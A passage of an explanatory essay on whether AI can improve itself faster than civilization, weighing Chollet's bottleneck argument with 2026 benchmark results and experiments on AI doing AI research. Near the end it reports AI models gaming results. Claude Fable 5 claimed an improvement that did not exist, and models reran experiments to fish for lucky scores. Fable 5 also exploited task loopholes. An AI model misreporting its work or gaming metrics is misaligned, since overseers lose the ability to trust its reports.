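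Chollet's test ARC-AGI-3 measures a different ability, learning in unfamiliar surroundings. It consists of turn-based games on a colored grid, and players aren't told the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that the score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take when they first play the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind the test, launched it in March and announced that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%.

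That gap closed within six months, at least in one version of the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives the September results, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest.

| Results from | System | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | Under 1% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
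| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with the near-perfect result. But people also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter seems the fairer setup for comparing a machine with a person. The adapter also gives the model no strategy for the games, unlike the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, which has the model write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program and plan with it.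 They reached about 99% on the public games with older models, but they supplied part of the method themselves.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI.

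Astra's result does not show that the historical claim is now false on Chollet's own measure, because the test is narrower than the measure. ARC Prize set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. They came from a pool of about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. Astra has therefore beaten a typical player, whereas the claim compares a machine with its designer. Counting actions also leaves out everything a model learned before the game began, which Chollet's definition is supposed to take into account. The games are also small and predictable, which is one reason ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. ARC Prize plans to launch a successor to the test in early 2027 that tests whether AI can come up with new ideas. The best machines have passed the typical person at learning games of this kind, but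 whether they have done so at learning in general is undecided.

None of these machines is the work of one person. The AlphaGo Zero paper has seventeen authors, and large companies built Claude and GPT-6 Astra with chips, data and mathematics from many thousands more people. So even if one of these systems is smarter than any human, that doesn't by itself refute a claim about a single brain working alone. But Chollet also forecast that civilization would need centuries to build superhuman AI, and that now looks much too long.

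## Whether the limit on one person applies to an AI

Chollet's conclusion depends on extending the limit on one person to an AI. The strongest argument for this step is that large organizations built the best AI systems of 2026. Good and Chalmers both reasoned that a machine better than its designers at designing machines could outdo their best work, and so build something better than itself.

Good's argument works only if "designers" means the same thing throughout. If civilization built the machine, the machine has to be better at design than civilization, not just smarter than any one person. Suppose one person has a design ability of 1, civilization has 1,000, and it takes all 1,000 to build a machine with an ability of 10. That machine is a better designer than any human, but it is far from able to build another like itself. It only raises civilization's total to 1,010. This is Chollet's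 picture of AI as one more contributor, and Good's argument doesn't rule it out.

But the made-up numbers show only that superhuman AI could have such a limit, whereas Chollet says it will. A hundred of these machines would match civilization if their abilities simply added up.

### The proportionality thesis

Even a machine that surpassed civilization would guarantee only one further step. The loop can continue at full strength only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

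Suppose designers with an intelligence of 100 build a machine with 110. If the thesis holds, each machine can build one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, so the next two reach 121 and 133, and the eighth machine passes 200. If instead each gain is half the size of the one before, the series runs 110, 115, 117.5 and never reaches 120. Every machine in both series designs a better one, but only the first series goes far beyond human intelligence.

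Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind and thought them unlikely. He argued that small differences in ability among people already make large differences in what they design, and gave the difference between Turing and an average person as an example. Chollet could answer that Turing needed decades of other people's work in mathematical logic, but the others who had read that work didn't come up with the Turing machine. Crivello makes much the same point about Einstein, who found special relativity as a patent clerk while physicists with tenure did not. Chollet uses Einstein to argue the opposite, that a genius who never meets the right problem remains a patent clerk. Einstein's life fits both readings, and neither shows how design ability would grow in machines well beyond the human level.

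### Copies, speed and stored knowledge

Crivello's main reply to the extension is that developers wouldn't stop at one seed AI. Once they have built it, they can run a million copies, which nobody can do with a gifted human. However, copies of one model share its blind spots, and many of them may pursue the same bad idea. Economists allow for duplicated effort by assuming that the output of L researchers grows as L raised to some power below 1. If that power is one half, a million copies would get as much done as a thousand researchers whose work never overlapped, which is still the output of a large research institute.

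Chollet might say that a million cooperating copies are a civilization and not a single mind. His incapacity claim would then survive, but it would no longer support his conclusion that AI will improve only at civilization's pace, because machines that exchange results in seconds could improve faster. Yudkowsky, in his reply for MIRI, says he can't see what the word "individual" adds to Chollet's account, because a hundred agents acting coherently have the same practical effect as one. Extending the limit from a person to an AI seems weakest here, since a person is limited partly by being only one person and an AI can run as many copies.

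An AI could also run faster than a brain. Chollet wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky replied by imagining AI researchers sped up 1,000 times, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress would be perhaps 50 times faster, since the researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computations. He also guessed that making chips 1,000 times faster, with researchers at normal speed, would speed up progress by at most a factor of 5. His first estimate allows for bottlenecks that remove 95% of the extra speed, but a year of progress would still take only about a week.

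An AI can also start from much of what civilization has written down. Every newborn starts from nothing and might read a few thousand books in a lifetime, whereas developers can train a model on a large share of all public text and then copy the result. The model can therefore build on civilization's past work without having to repeat it. But much of what people know isn't in any text. The staff of a chip factory know things about running it that no manual contains, and an AI without access to them would have to learn those things from experience.

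Yudkowsky also asks why the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that no human can reach the Moon. Chollet can fairly answer that no human got there alone, since the Apollo program employed some 400,000 people. But chimpanzees live in groups too, and those groups have never developed anything like rocketry. A difference between brains apparently made possible a far larger difference between societies. So we can't infer the limits of one kind of mind from those of another, even when the minds work in groups. The analogy doesn't show, however, that AI will surpass us as we surpassed chimpanzees.

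The other analogy is a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that people combine inefficiently, because speech is a slow link between brains, and that one slightly better mind can beat a crowd. Crivello gives a similar example, in which 1.2 million people controlling one game of *Pokémon* over the internet took 394 hours to finish it, while a child playing alone can finish in about 25. Neither game is much evidence about research, however, because both crowds had to agree on one move at a time. Researchers can divide a problem and work on the parts in parallel, which is how civilization gets most of its advantage.

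### Chollet's bottlenecks

Chollet gave his best defense in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *François Chollet*. He said recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" but typically doesn't end in an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He imagined a device that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating harder. Air resistance would limit its speed, and if someone removed the air, some other limit would take over.

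Chollet's main example was science, which he considered the closest thing we have to a self-improving superhuman AI. Science produces computers and the internet, which speed up science. Yet he argued that it uses exponentially growing resources to make linear progress, because the easy discoveries are made first, newcomers have more to learn, and larger groups spend more time coordinating. He cited work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries over the past century or more. The ratings stayed flat over time in physics, biology and medicine. Chollet called his argument an intuition, not a proof, which is milder than the language of his essay.

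Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential. But he thought that a large and fast enough simulated population, even of average people, would speed up discovery. He also thought science was already accelerating because it keeps producing better tools for research.

Whether progress is linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Experts' ratings of significance have no agreed scale, so a flat graph of them is weak evidence that progress is linear.

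Chollet also undercut his own case in the interview by saying it was no coincidence that progress stays linear, because researchers expect linear progress and resources adjust to maintain it. If that is right, progress is linear because of how much people choose to invest, and it could accelerate if a workforce of machines grew much faster than any human workforce.

The disagreement comes down to how much each step of progress adds to the machines' capacity for research. If each step takes twice as much work as the one before, as Chollet argues, and the first step takes a year, that added capacity determines how long later steps take.

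| Research capacity after each step | Time the fifth step takes | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as large | about 3 years | slows down |
| 2 times as large | 1 year | linear |
| 3 times as large | about 2.4 months | speeds up |

Progress can accelerate even if the friction is as bad as Chollet says. To rule that out, he must also claim that research capacity never grows faster than the difficulty of research. That may be true of human science, where training a new researcher takes 25 years, but it is much less obviously true of software, which its owners can copy as soon as they have the chips to run it.

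The bottom row can't go on forever, since it would fit infinitely many steps into three years. Ord shows that growth of this kind requires the "generation time", the time needed to go once around the loop, to shrink toward zero. Training a model or building a chip plant probably takes some minimum time. If so, growth becomes linear if each round adds a fixed amount, or exponential if each round adds a fixed percentage. It may also level off when the hardware, the data or the algorithms reach their limits. An AI that designs a better successor therefore doesn't make an explosion inevitable, which Alexander also concluded from his theorem. Ord adds that even without an explosion, a tenfold speed-up would put a decade of progress into each year and could be dangerous.

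Some people who expect a great deal from AI still defend the bottleneck argument. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* says a runaway loop would need models that keep producing better models, gains that grow from one round to the next, and no loss of efficiency along the way. It predicts that AI will become central to AI development but that friction will keep the trend closer to linear than exponential.

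Chollet now runs a lab, Ndea, that aims to replace neural networks with compact symbolic programs. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) discusses whether AGI could fit in 10,000 lines of code. If it could, a single programmer could type it within months. Civilization would still have supplied most of the ideas. But an AI looking for a better program of that size might not have to wait for new chip plants or enormous training runs, which are the most plausible bottlenecks today.

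### What AI has done in AI research so far

An AI could help people build its successor, lead the work under their supervision, or do it without them. Chollet expects AI to help, as every earlier tool has. Only an AI that built a better successor without people would directly contradict the claim that the limit on one person also applies to an AI.

AI already helps a great deal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. By August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, but the company did not believe that AI had even doubled the speed of its research.

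A bottleneck would produce that gap. If AI does a fraction p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. That is only 1.7 times as fast when p is 40%, but 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, at least until the computing time for experiments becomes the limit. Chollet's argument is therefore strong while people do a substantial part of the work, but it weakens quickly as their part shrinks.

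People's part in AI research is shrinking. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People supervised the work, and the company relied on ratings by its own models, so the figure depends on what those models classified as leading. In an earlier internal test on difficult moments from real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

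The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a model that has learned from a lot of text into a useful assistant. Sol did this AI development with little human direction, but Luna is the weaker model, so Sol did not produce anything better than itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

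Tests in which AI did research without people have gone worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The group compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

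Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A designer can succeed without fully understanding its product if it can recognize improvement, but these models were presenting noise as improvement. When Epoch AI tried the newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human method, they still didn't fully match it. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying one out.

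The 15% is less damning than it looks, because the human method was a published success chosen afterward from a whole field's work. Most researchers given one attempt and the same computing budget would probably not have matched it either. The experiment in effect compared a single AI with one of civilization's better results, and Chollet says an individual must lose that comparison.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reports a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, and had those researchers judge the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second run with a different model failed in the same ways. The coauthors recorded their predictions beforehand, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement*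 (2026). Two questions are a small sample, though the researchers knew the problems unusually well.

Models do much better when someone else has defined success. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, reports a test in which models tried to cut the time one chip needs to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. Fable 5 achieved a state-of-the-art result but also exploited loopholes in the task. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a newer test, in which agents had to devise their own experiments and measures of success for 25 machine-learning problems, with twelve hours of access to powerful chips. All five models tested fell below the target.

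As of December 2026, no public test shows an AI building a better successor without people. These failures may not last. In June Anthropic said that full recursive self-improvement had not happened but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Epoch AI's two original models have since had several successors. In November the evaluation group METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure".
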